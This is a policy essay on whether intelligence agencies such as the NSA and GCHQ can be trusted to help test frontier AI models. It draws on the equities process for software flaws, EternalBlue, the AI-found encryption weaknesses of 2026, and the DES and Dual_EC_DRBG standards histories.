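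AISI's current leaders have more varied backgrounds. Jade Leung used to work on governance at OpenAI. She became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is also "Security Advisor" to the government's AI Taskforce, so a job title containing "security" is poor evidence that someone came from the security services.

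Research on other regulators suggests that career incentives don't always make officials lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers who left the SEC, an American financial regulator, for private law firms had on average pursued their cases more aggressively than other SEC lawyers, perhaps because this showed future employers how good they were. A GCHQ official on loan to AISI might likewise want to impress people with rigorous work. But an official who expects to return to GCHQ only has to impress GCHQ, whose advice they may need to question.

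### Dependence on an agency's information and facilities

A body depends on an agency if it can't do an important part of its work without the agency's secrets, laboratories or goodwill. The agency might use this as leverage by stopping its help after an inconvenient finding, or by sharing only the material that supports one conclusion. It could also refuse to help for good reasons, such as protecting a source whose life would be in danger.

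These explanations are very hard to tell apart, even for insiders. When Tulsi Gabbard was director of national intelligence, staff in her office said that the CIA had consistently blocked one of her task forces from seeing intelligence. According to the Miami Herald, the CIA said that the task force had recklessly bypassed the normal procedures for sharing and declassifying secrets. Gabbard's office oversaw the intelligence agencies and still couldn't get what it wanted. A testing centre in the Commerce Department would have much less leverage.

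An agency can also influence a civilian body earlier, when the body decides what to test. AISI says it works with "security partners", including the National Cyber Security Centre, to identify ways that AI could make cyberattacks more harmful. It then works out which abilities a model would need and builds tests for them. This is a sensible way to make tests realistic, but a danger that nobody raises at the start may never be tested for. AISI also has other sources, such as its own researchers, AI companies and academics. A body that got all its scenarios from one agency would be more likely to miss dangers, even if every scenario was accurate.

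### Deferring to claims that nobody can check

In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, James Kwak argues that regulators can come to share an industry's views because they identify with its people, respect their status or know them socially. Intelligence officers have a source of status that bankers lack, because they can claim, often truthfully, to have seen information the listener hasn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and a civilian body should be just as cautious about accepting an agency's secret conclusions about a model.

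A deferential body would ask a company for data but accept a bare assertion from an agency. It would also almost never disagree with the agency. The innocent explanation is that the agency is usually right, and a little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a body and an agency each judge whether models are dangerous, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is

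0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

Over 25 models, the civilian body and the agency should disagree four or five times, with a less than 1% chance that they never disagree. A perfect record of agreement would therefore be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that the body defers to the agency, because two teams that read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The body could find out more by recording its own verdict before it hears the agency's, then counting how often it changes its mind and in which direction. No civilian AI body is publicly known to keep such a record.

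### Would companies stop cooperating?

During the May 2026 dispute over who should test models, Commerce officials argued that a testing centre inside the intelligence community would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation. They also thought other countries would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The article does not name the officials, who had a stake in the outcome.

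The argument is still plausible, because a company that submits an unreleased model may be handing over a version without safeguards, and the NSA might find uses for it. The company's foreign customers might also wonder what else it had agreed to. According to a report carried by KEYT in August 2026, much of the industry wanted CAISI as its point of contact because of its expertise and existing agreements. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

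But companies haven't avoided classified work. Anthropic let nuclear weapons experts test Claude in a top secret setting in 2024, and the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in 2026 allow classified testing. In each case the company dealt with a civilian department, even when people with clearances did the testing. This is good evidence that companies will accept security agencies as participants, but weaker evidence that they would accept one in charge.

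The scheme under Executive Order 14409 is closer to a real test, since the NSA director decides which models count as covered. The NSA's deputy director discussed the scheme in August without naming the companies taking part, according to Nextgov/FCW, so outsiders can't count refusals. Companies may also take part out of fear. After Commerce forced two Anthropic models out of circulation in June, a competitor might submit its next model to the NSA without trusting the agency at all. Goodwill will matter less if reporting to the government becomes compulsory. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

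Technology companies resisted intelligence agencies more after the Snowden disclosures revealed a relationship that the companies and their customers had not agreed to. In June 2013, newspapers published NSA documents describing PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others. That October, the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ had also secretly tapped the links between data centres belonging to Google and Yahoo. Both companies encrypted those links, and over the next few years the industry made strong encryption normal in phones and messaging apps. Companies that had quietly complied with surveillance orders became much more willing to fight them in court and in public.

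The commercial damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. In August 2013, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, based on assumptions about how much of the foreign market they would lose. American companies went on to increase their share of the European cloud market. Amazon's commercial business kept growing while it built a $600 million cloud service for the CIA under a publicly known contract. Customers seem to tolerate open work for an intelligence agency much better than secret access to their data. For AI testing, this suggests that publishing the terms of an agency's access may matter more than keeping the agency out.

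### Would other countries trust the results?

The damage to agreements between governments was greater and lasted longer. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. More than 4,000 companies then relied on an arrangement called Safe Harbour to send personal data from the EU to the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. In July 2020 it also struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance law did not limit the agencies enough or give Europeans an effective remedy. A third agreement followed in 2023, after President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and set up a body to hear complaints.

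A civilian department can negotiate an agreement in good faith and lose it because of what an intelligence agency in the same government does. The Commerce Department ran Safe Harbour, and the agreement failed without any suggestion that Commerce was spying. Keeping AI testing in Commerce would therefore not be enough to reassure foreign governments if they thought the NSA could get the results. The parallel is imperfect because the European court was protecting the personal data of millions of people, while a model test may involve none. European law also gives citizens no similar way to challenge an American report on a model.

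The international network of AI institutes offers more direct evidence, but not much. The United States launched the network in November 2024 with nine other members, including Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls its coordinating role "increasingly nominal", citing American withdrawal from joint testing and the American and British refusal to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in 2025. The United States can't have withdrawn completely, since CAISI and AISI later assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. In the paper's account, the network weakened because the United States and Britain lost interest. The paper doesn't describe other members refusing to work with a tester because of its ties to intelligence agencies.

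Some of the evidence even points the other way. France is a member, and its evaluation institute answers partly to a defence and security secretariat. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including one in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's software for running tests. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Other institutes can inspect the software's code, which probably matters more to them than who AISI's partners are, but they couldn't check a classified test in the same way.

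The most recent breakdown of trust came in September 2026, when the White House briefly asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AISI. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models in America first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", Stan reports. Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House put the security of American systems ahead of an ally whose testers work closely with GCHQ, though it did not accuse AISI of being careless or untrustworthy.

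## Can an agency that uses AI for spying and hacking judge which models are dangerous?

An agency such as the NSA can probably judge a model's hacking ability better than almost any civilian body, but its advice on who should have the model is harder to trust. The NSA defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws helps with both jobs. Its record on disclosing such flaws is mixed. It kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for more than five years, until somebody stole the tool that exploited it. North Korean hackers then used the stolen tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. But in December 2026, the NSA warned the public about weaknesses in encryption that a codebreaking agency might have preferred to keep secret.

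### One model, two uses

Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular email server. The NSA's defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it, because American hospitals run the server. The agency's hackers might want to leave the flaw alone so they could read a foreign ministry's email. The NSA can't satisfy both, because a fix would protect the ministry as well as the hospitals. AI makes this conflict worse by helping both defenders and attackers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's auditors, describes defenders using generative AI to detect flaws in source code and attackers using AI agents to test malicious software against security products.

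A decision about a whole model matters more than one about a single flaw. Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that AI could speed up the discovery of flaws and leave governments with fewer exploits, which are working methods for using a flaw to break in. The NSA therefore has a reason to want a strong model early and to want everyone else to get it late. It may also have good defensive reasons for wanting both.

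| Decision | A defender's reason | An attacker's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before anyone else | Find weaknesses in government networks | Find weaknesses in foreign networks |
| Delay the general release | Give software makers time to fix flaws | Keep using flaws that others would find with the model |
| Limit who gets early access | Keep the model from criminals and hostile states | Keep foreign targets from strengthening their defences |
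| Keep the test results secret | Avoid teaching attackers | Hide which methods work |

So a recommendation to delay a model reveals little about the motive behind it. Outsiders would learn more from what the agency did during the delay, especially whether it told software makers about the flaws it had found.

### The NSA's demand for models

By August 2026 the NSA was experimenting with Mythos for both purposes, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said the agency wanted access to all models. A national security directive from June also told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, according to Defense One. A reported $9 billion request for chips suggests the security agencies also want much more computing power for AI.

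"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy on government computers, or receives it only for security testing. A company can watch for misuse on its own service but would probably see little of what an agency did with a copy on a classified network. Kosiba said that people would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. That is reassuring about surveillance, but an agency can obey every surveillance law and still prefer that a model stay off the market.

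The NSA may already have more influence over releases than the public scheme suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't identify the models or give the reasons, and nothing in his account suggests that the NSA was protecting its own hacking operations. But Executive Order 14409 rules out a mandatory licence. If his account is right, some developers have secretly faced something close to a licence requirement, and outsiders cannot check its purpose.

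### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has also fought an AI company over what its models may do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the second day.

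On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations.

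The courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and by early December there was no public sign of a later ruling.

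The NSA is in an awkward position as a judge because its director decides whether Anthropic's models count as covered frontier models while working for a department that has been fighting Anthropic in court. There is no evidence that the dispute has affected any such decision, and the NSA's own interests seem to have favored working with Anthropic. Defense One reports that the agency obtained exceptions that let it keep working with the company, and attributes its temporary loss of Mythos 5 to the export controls. But a developer that refuses the military's terms might reasonably wonder whether a military agency will judge its next model fairly.

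### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

The government handles the conflict over individual flaws through a formal process called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means interests). It covers zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Healey and Daniel (2026) note in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

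The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on its review board: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. Defense's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. A White House official chairs the board, but the NSA runs its secretariat.

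An agency that finds a new flaw sends it to the secretariat with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, the board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the software maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

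Under the charter, the board should consider how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It should weigh these against the intelligence the flaw could produce and whether the agencies could get that intelligence some other way. It should also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

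Some flaws are never weighed in this way, because an agreement with a foreign partner or a private supplier prevents the government from disclosing them. An agency that finds a weakness in a cryptographic function certified by the NSA has to report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the board. This makes technical sense, but it also lets the country's main codebreakers see the weakness before the board does.

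The government publishes little about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The first public annual figures, for 2023, filled a single page. The government had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had first come up in earlier years, but it did not reveal how many it was keeping. According to Fortune (2016), Jason Healey, who co-wrote *After the Flood*, estimated in 2016 from interviews and budget documents that the NSA held dozens of flaws, while most of his audience at a hacking conference had guessed hundreds.

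Commerce votes in this process, and the White House chairs it. The NSA director decides whether to label a model "covered". The government therefore shares power more widely over a single flaw in a printer than over the label for a model that might find thousands of flaws. The label restricts nothing by itself, but nobody has set up an equivalent of the board to decide which models get it.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

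EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers across a network without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary. Some had argued over whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

The NSA then lost control of it. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on April 14. On May 12, WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, began using the tool to spread. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

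England's National Health Service was among the worst disrupted. The National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of 236 hospital and other trusts, along with 595 family doctors' practices, and estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. The Russian attack NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in June, also used EternalBlue. The White House estimated that it caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

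The NSA was not the only one at fault. Users had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry, and the infected hospitals had not installed it. But if the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had about five years, and most would probably have received the fix through routine updates or by replacing old machines. The public cannot judge whether the secrecy was worth it overall, because the benefits are still classified. It also does not know whether the review board ever considered this flaw. The case does show that a small stockpile can be dangerous, since this damage came largely from one flaw.

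### Will AI make flaws harder to keep?

The case for keeping a flaw depends partly on nobody else finding it. If outsiders have a probability r of finding it in any year, the chance that they find it within n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. At that rate, if an agency keeps a flaw secret for five years, there is about a 25% chance that somebody else will find it. Using other data, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that researchers independently rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. At 20% a year, the chance over five years is 67%.

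Both estimates predate models that can search code on their own. If widely available AI raised the rate to 20% a month, the chance of rediscovery within a year would be 93%. The 20% is only an illustration, but AI does seem likely to raise the rate. According to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished, slides from a Microsoft meeting listed 231 flaws that Mythos had found in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, in April 2026 alone, 90 of them rated "critical" and 141 "important". Not all of these are comparable to the flaws the review board sees, but a board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle with anything like that volume.

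Healey and Daniel conclude that the process has to change, and *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate. Companies can now use the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to share flaws that AI models have found, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The Treasury has to consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, so companies may want to know whether the agency's hackers can see their reports before a fix exists.

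Faster rediscovery should reduce the conflict of interest in the long run, because a flaw that stays secret for only three months isn't worth much to an agency. In the short run, it makes the timing of a release more important. An agency that gets a model weeks before everyone else can find flaws that nobody else can find yet, but it loses that advantage when the public gets the model. The conflict is therefore strongest while a government is deciding whether to delay a release.

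### What attackers know about defence

A civilian body should still consider the NSA's technical judgement. People who break into networks for a living know which flaws matter in practice, how to combine several small ones, and what real defenders notice. The NSA can also test a model against networks with active defenders, which AISI's first simulations lacked.

Agencies with a dual role have also reported flaws they could have used themselves. In May 2019, Microsoft credited GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre with finding BlueKeep, a flaw that could have let malicious software spread between Windows computers much as WannaCry had. In January 2020, the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a flaw in Windows 10 that let attackers forge the digital certificates used to verify software and websites.

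GCHQ's procedure for deciding whether to disclose security vulnerabilities, published in 2018, starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, who is responsible for cyber defence, chairs the committee that oversees the most difficult cases. The chief executive still reports to GCHQ's director, although an independent commissioner reviews how the process works.

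An attacker's skills are most useful for judging how well a model can break into a defended system, and civilian testers can often check that judgment with their own experiments. Hacking experience gives an agency no special authority on whether hospitals, foreign companies or the public should have the model, and this is the question where the agency's own interests are most likely to affect its judgment.

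### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

The dual role faced an unusually hard test in late 2026. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets, and the NSA works on both protecting and breaking it. AI companies had already published some research on the subject. In July, Anthropic described how its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

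The next discoveries were more serious. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

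The public learned of this on December 2, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

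Britain backed the warning but could add little to it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said his agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". The centre did not change its timetable, under which the most important systems are due to switch by the end of 2030.

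In their own account on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had independently discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods used online, during tests of models they had not yet released. Both had "promptly" told the US government, according to the statement, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. They also argued that testing models for this ability gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

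*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". Anthropic had just published separate papers on theoretical weaknesses in two of the new standards, and people mixed up the two findings. With no official details, rumours spread online that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

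The NSA deserves some credit. It was encouraging the whole country to abandon methods that the agency might have learned to break, and VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. But the NSA would have struggled to keep the secret for long. Two companies had found the weaknesses independently, a third was making progress, and American military networks needed protection too. The warning is therefore weaker evidence about the NSA's instincts than it would be if nobody else had known about the weaknesses.

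The remaining secrecy could serve either defense or spying. Publishing the details would help attackers, and the companies also want to withhold their methods. But the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, and a codebreaking agency can do the same to foreign governments that are slow to switch. There is no evidence that the agency is using these discoveries this way.

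If VandeHei is right that the companies told CAISI, a civilian body had at least heard about the problem. But neither CAISI nor NIST joined the three offices behind the government's reassurance, although NIST sets the standards everyone is supposed to move to. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency able to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. This is plausible for encryption, but it underrates CAISI, which has run dozens of model evaluations, including tests of hacking.

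### To split the NSA or merge it

In December 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, a five-member review group advised President Obama to separate the NSA's spying from its defensive work. The group included Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), recommended moving the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group saw a conflict of interest between looking for ways into a system and closing them. It also worried that companies would not trust a defender that belonged to a spy agency.

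The group wanted the two sides to keep sharing technical knowledge after the split. It also advised that the government should generally get unknown flaws fixed quickly, and use them only rarely and briefly, for high-priority intelligence and with senior approval. In 2014 the White House said it had strengthened the equities process, which it described as biased towards disclosure, but it did not split off the defensive arm.

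In 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, did the opposite of what the group had recommended and merged the agency's defensive and spying directorates into a single operations directorate. He argued that the two sides relied on the same skills and often worked on the same networks, so separating them slowed both down. Critics replied that companies would find it even harder to tell which side they were talking to.

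The NSA partly reversed course in October 2019, when it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head and a more public role. The Windows 10 disclosure followed three months later. The timing suggests the new structure may have encouraged disclosure, but the agency has never published disclosure rates from before and after each reorganisation, so outsiders can't tell how much the structure affects disclosure.

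After a split, the new agency would have lost some of its daily contact with people who knew how attacks worked, and would have had to compete with the NSA for a small number of experts. It would also have answered to the same defence secretary, so it might have been no more independent in a dispute like the one with Anthropic. Today the same director is responsible for the NSA's spying, its defensive work and deciding which models count as covered. By long practice, the director also commands the military's hackers at Cyber Command.

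## What happened when other civilian bodies relied on intelligence agencies?

Two cases are unusually well documented. NIST, the American standards institute that now houses CAISI, took advice on encryption from the NSA for decades. The advice made one important cipher stronger, but NIST also published a random-number generator that almost certainly had an NSA back door. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors in Iraq needed governments' intelligence to find hidden weapons programmes. They lost much of their standing when newspapers reported that American agencies had used the mission to spy. The inspectors who went in from 2002 also accepted intelligence, but they checked it and found several of the most important claims false.

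### DES, a stronger cipher with a short key

In the early 1970s, the US government wanted a single good method for encrypting its unclassified computer data. It gave the job of finding one to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988. The bureau knew little about cryptography, so it asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. Its first public call for designs, in May 1973, drew few responses, and IBM submitted its design only after a second call in August 1974. The bureau and the NSA judged IBM's design the best submitted, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

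IBM had started from its earlier cipher, Lucifer. The key, the secret string of binary digits used to encrypt and decrypt a message, shrank from 128 bits to 56. The "S-boxes", tables that scramble the data, also changed, without explanation. Many outside cryptographers suspected that the NSA had used both changes to weaken the cipher.

They were wrong about the S-boxes. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of slightly different messages and compares the results. It worked well on several ciphers but surprisingly badly on DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), from NIST's Visiting Committee on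 Advanced Technology, Microsoft security specialist Steve Lipner adds that Lucifer's original S-boxes would have given less than 56 bits of protection against someone who knew the attack. DES was therefore stronger than Lucifer despite its shorter key.

The suspicion about the key was better founded. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) records that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", though the committee found no tampering with the design. An attacker can try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. The bureau said its existing machines would need 17,000 years to try them all. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier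 Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, the same machine would have needed about 20 months to search the same share of keys.

Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted had expected DES to last five to ten years. That forecast was reasonable, but NIST supported DES for too long, until 2004. Experts still disagree about why the key was so short. Lipner points out that a short key made DES easier to build into the chips of the 1970s. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical reason for choosing 56 bits over 64 and saw the choice as an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives.

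Secrecy kept outsiders from knowing which of the two changes protected them and which exposed them, and they didn't find out for more than 15 years. IBM told a second workshop, in 1977, that it couldn't share all its design criteria because the NSA had asked it not to. The NSA had a real reason, since the criteria would have revealed the attack. The bureau was probably not much better off than the outsiders, because it was relying on the NSA's word that the cipher had no mathematical weakness.

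### Congress puts the civilians in charge

In September 1984 a White House directive gave the NSA's director a leading role in protecting government computers, including civilian ones that held sensitive but unclassified data. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the directive also set up a policy committee with 12 voting members from defence and intelligence agencies and 10 from civilian ones. In its own *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the privacy group EPIC quotes an internal NSA memo it obtained, which says the agency had "engineered" the directive.

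The NSA had a fair argument for taking over civilian computer security. In 1985, congressional auditors surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable, and the NSA knew more about security than anyone else in government. But critics worried about how it would use the power. Representative Jack Brooks told the House committee that the agency had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything".

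Congress sided with the critics in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the standards bureau responsible for protecting sensitive unclassified data. The bureau would use the NSA's guidelines only where it found them suitable. The president could overrule a standard, but had to do it personally and tell Congress.

A little over a year later, NIST signed an agreement with the NSA that seemed to give some of this authority back. It created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review NIST's technical plans before the public saw them. If the agencies couldn't settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of commerce and defence, and it could then go to the president. Neither agency could act on the disputed matter until it was resolved. In testimony for the congressional auditors, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National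 Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) objected that this gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. NIST replied that the clause covered only new research projects. Socolar answered that the NSA could still hold up a project that NIST thought worthwhile.

NIST's reliance on the NSA in the 1990s gave people reasons to worry. NIST adopted a digital signature method from the NSA that could not encrypt messages, though many users wanted a method that could do both. Most companies chose a rival called RSA. NIST then issued a standard for "escrowed" encryption, which hardly anyone wanted because government agencies held spare keys to people's devices and the algorithm was classified. But the NSA also corrected a flaw in SHA, a method it had designed for checking whether a file has been altered. It never published its reasons, though outside researchers later found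 attacks that showed the correction was worthwhile.

The Act gave NIST the authority to reject the NSA's advice but did not provide staff who could evaluate it. In the early 2000s, when the NSA proposed a generator based on a branch of mathematics called elliptic curves, NIST had no elliptic curve expert on its staff.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door

Encryption needs random numbers, because a key is only secret if nobody can guess it. Computers usually start with a small amount of real randomness and use a generator to produce many more numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. At each step it uses the state to produce an output, then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become secret keys, while others are sent openly over the internet. Anyone who can work out the state from a public output can predict the keys that follow.

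Dual_EC_DRBG does its sums with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it for numbers of the size used here. If the state is s, the generator computes

output = x(sQ)
next state = x(sP)

where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. An eavesdropper who sees the output can find the point sQ but can't get back to s, so the generator looks safe.

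Now suppose that whoever supplied the points had first picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. That person can multiply the eavesdropped point by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so the person who knows d can now predict all later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.

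Nobody can tell from P and Q whether someone kept d. The remedy is to generate Q by a public random procedure, so that nobody can learn d.

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe how they and other researchers tested the attack on real software. They didn't have the original d, so they substituted points of their own. With 16 processors, they took under three seconds to break a connection that used one version of a library from the security company RSA. Another version took about an hour, and Microsoft's software up to three hours.

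### How it became a standard

NIST first worked on the generator in a private-sector standards committee, where the NSA had proposed it. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, emailed Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key would be d. Johnson added that one could generate Q openly instead, but that the NSA had blocked this idea and told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had missed why this mattered. In his draft notes on the generator's security, he had written "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for someone such as "one of the NSA guys" to check his work.

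By 2005 members of the committee knew that a back door was possible, and two people at Certicom had described it in a patent application. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. NIST compromised by adding instructions for making new points. But the standard advised against doing so, and only products that used the NSA's points could be certified. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, found the NSA's argument very weak. Two devices don't need matching generators to communicate, so NIST could have changed the points without disrupting existing equipment.

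A second warning came in 2006, when researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the outputs weren't properly random. NIST could have fixed this by throwing away more of each output, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA said no fix was necessary, and NIST published the standard that June with the flaw still in it.

The International Organization for Standardization had also approved the generator by then, but its approval was not really independent. In 2003 its members were far along in drafting their own standard, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement, and the final version, published in 2005, included the generator. Three standards bodies eventually endorsed it, largely based on the same American text.

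In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. NIST wrote to a prominent critic that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

### What came out in 2013

On 5 September 2013, newspapers working from Edward Snowden's documents reported that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption. According to the New York Times, internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in the standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. More than 50 certified products included the generator, although that number doesn't show how many people used it.

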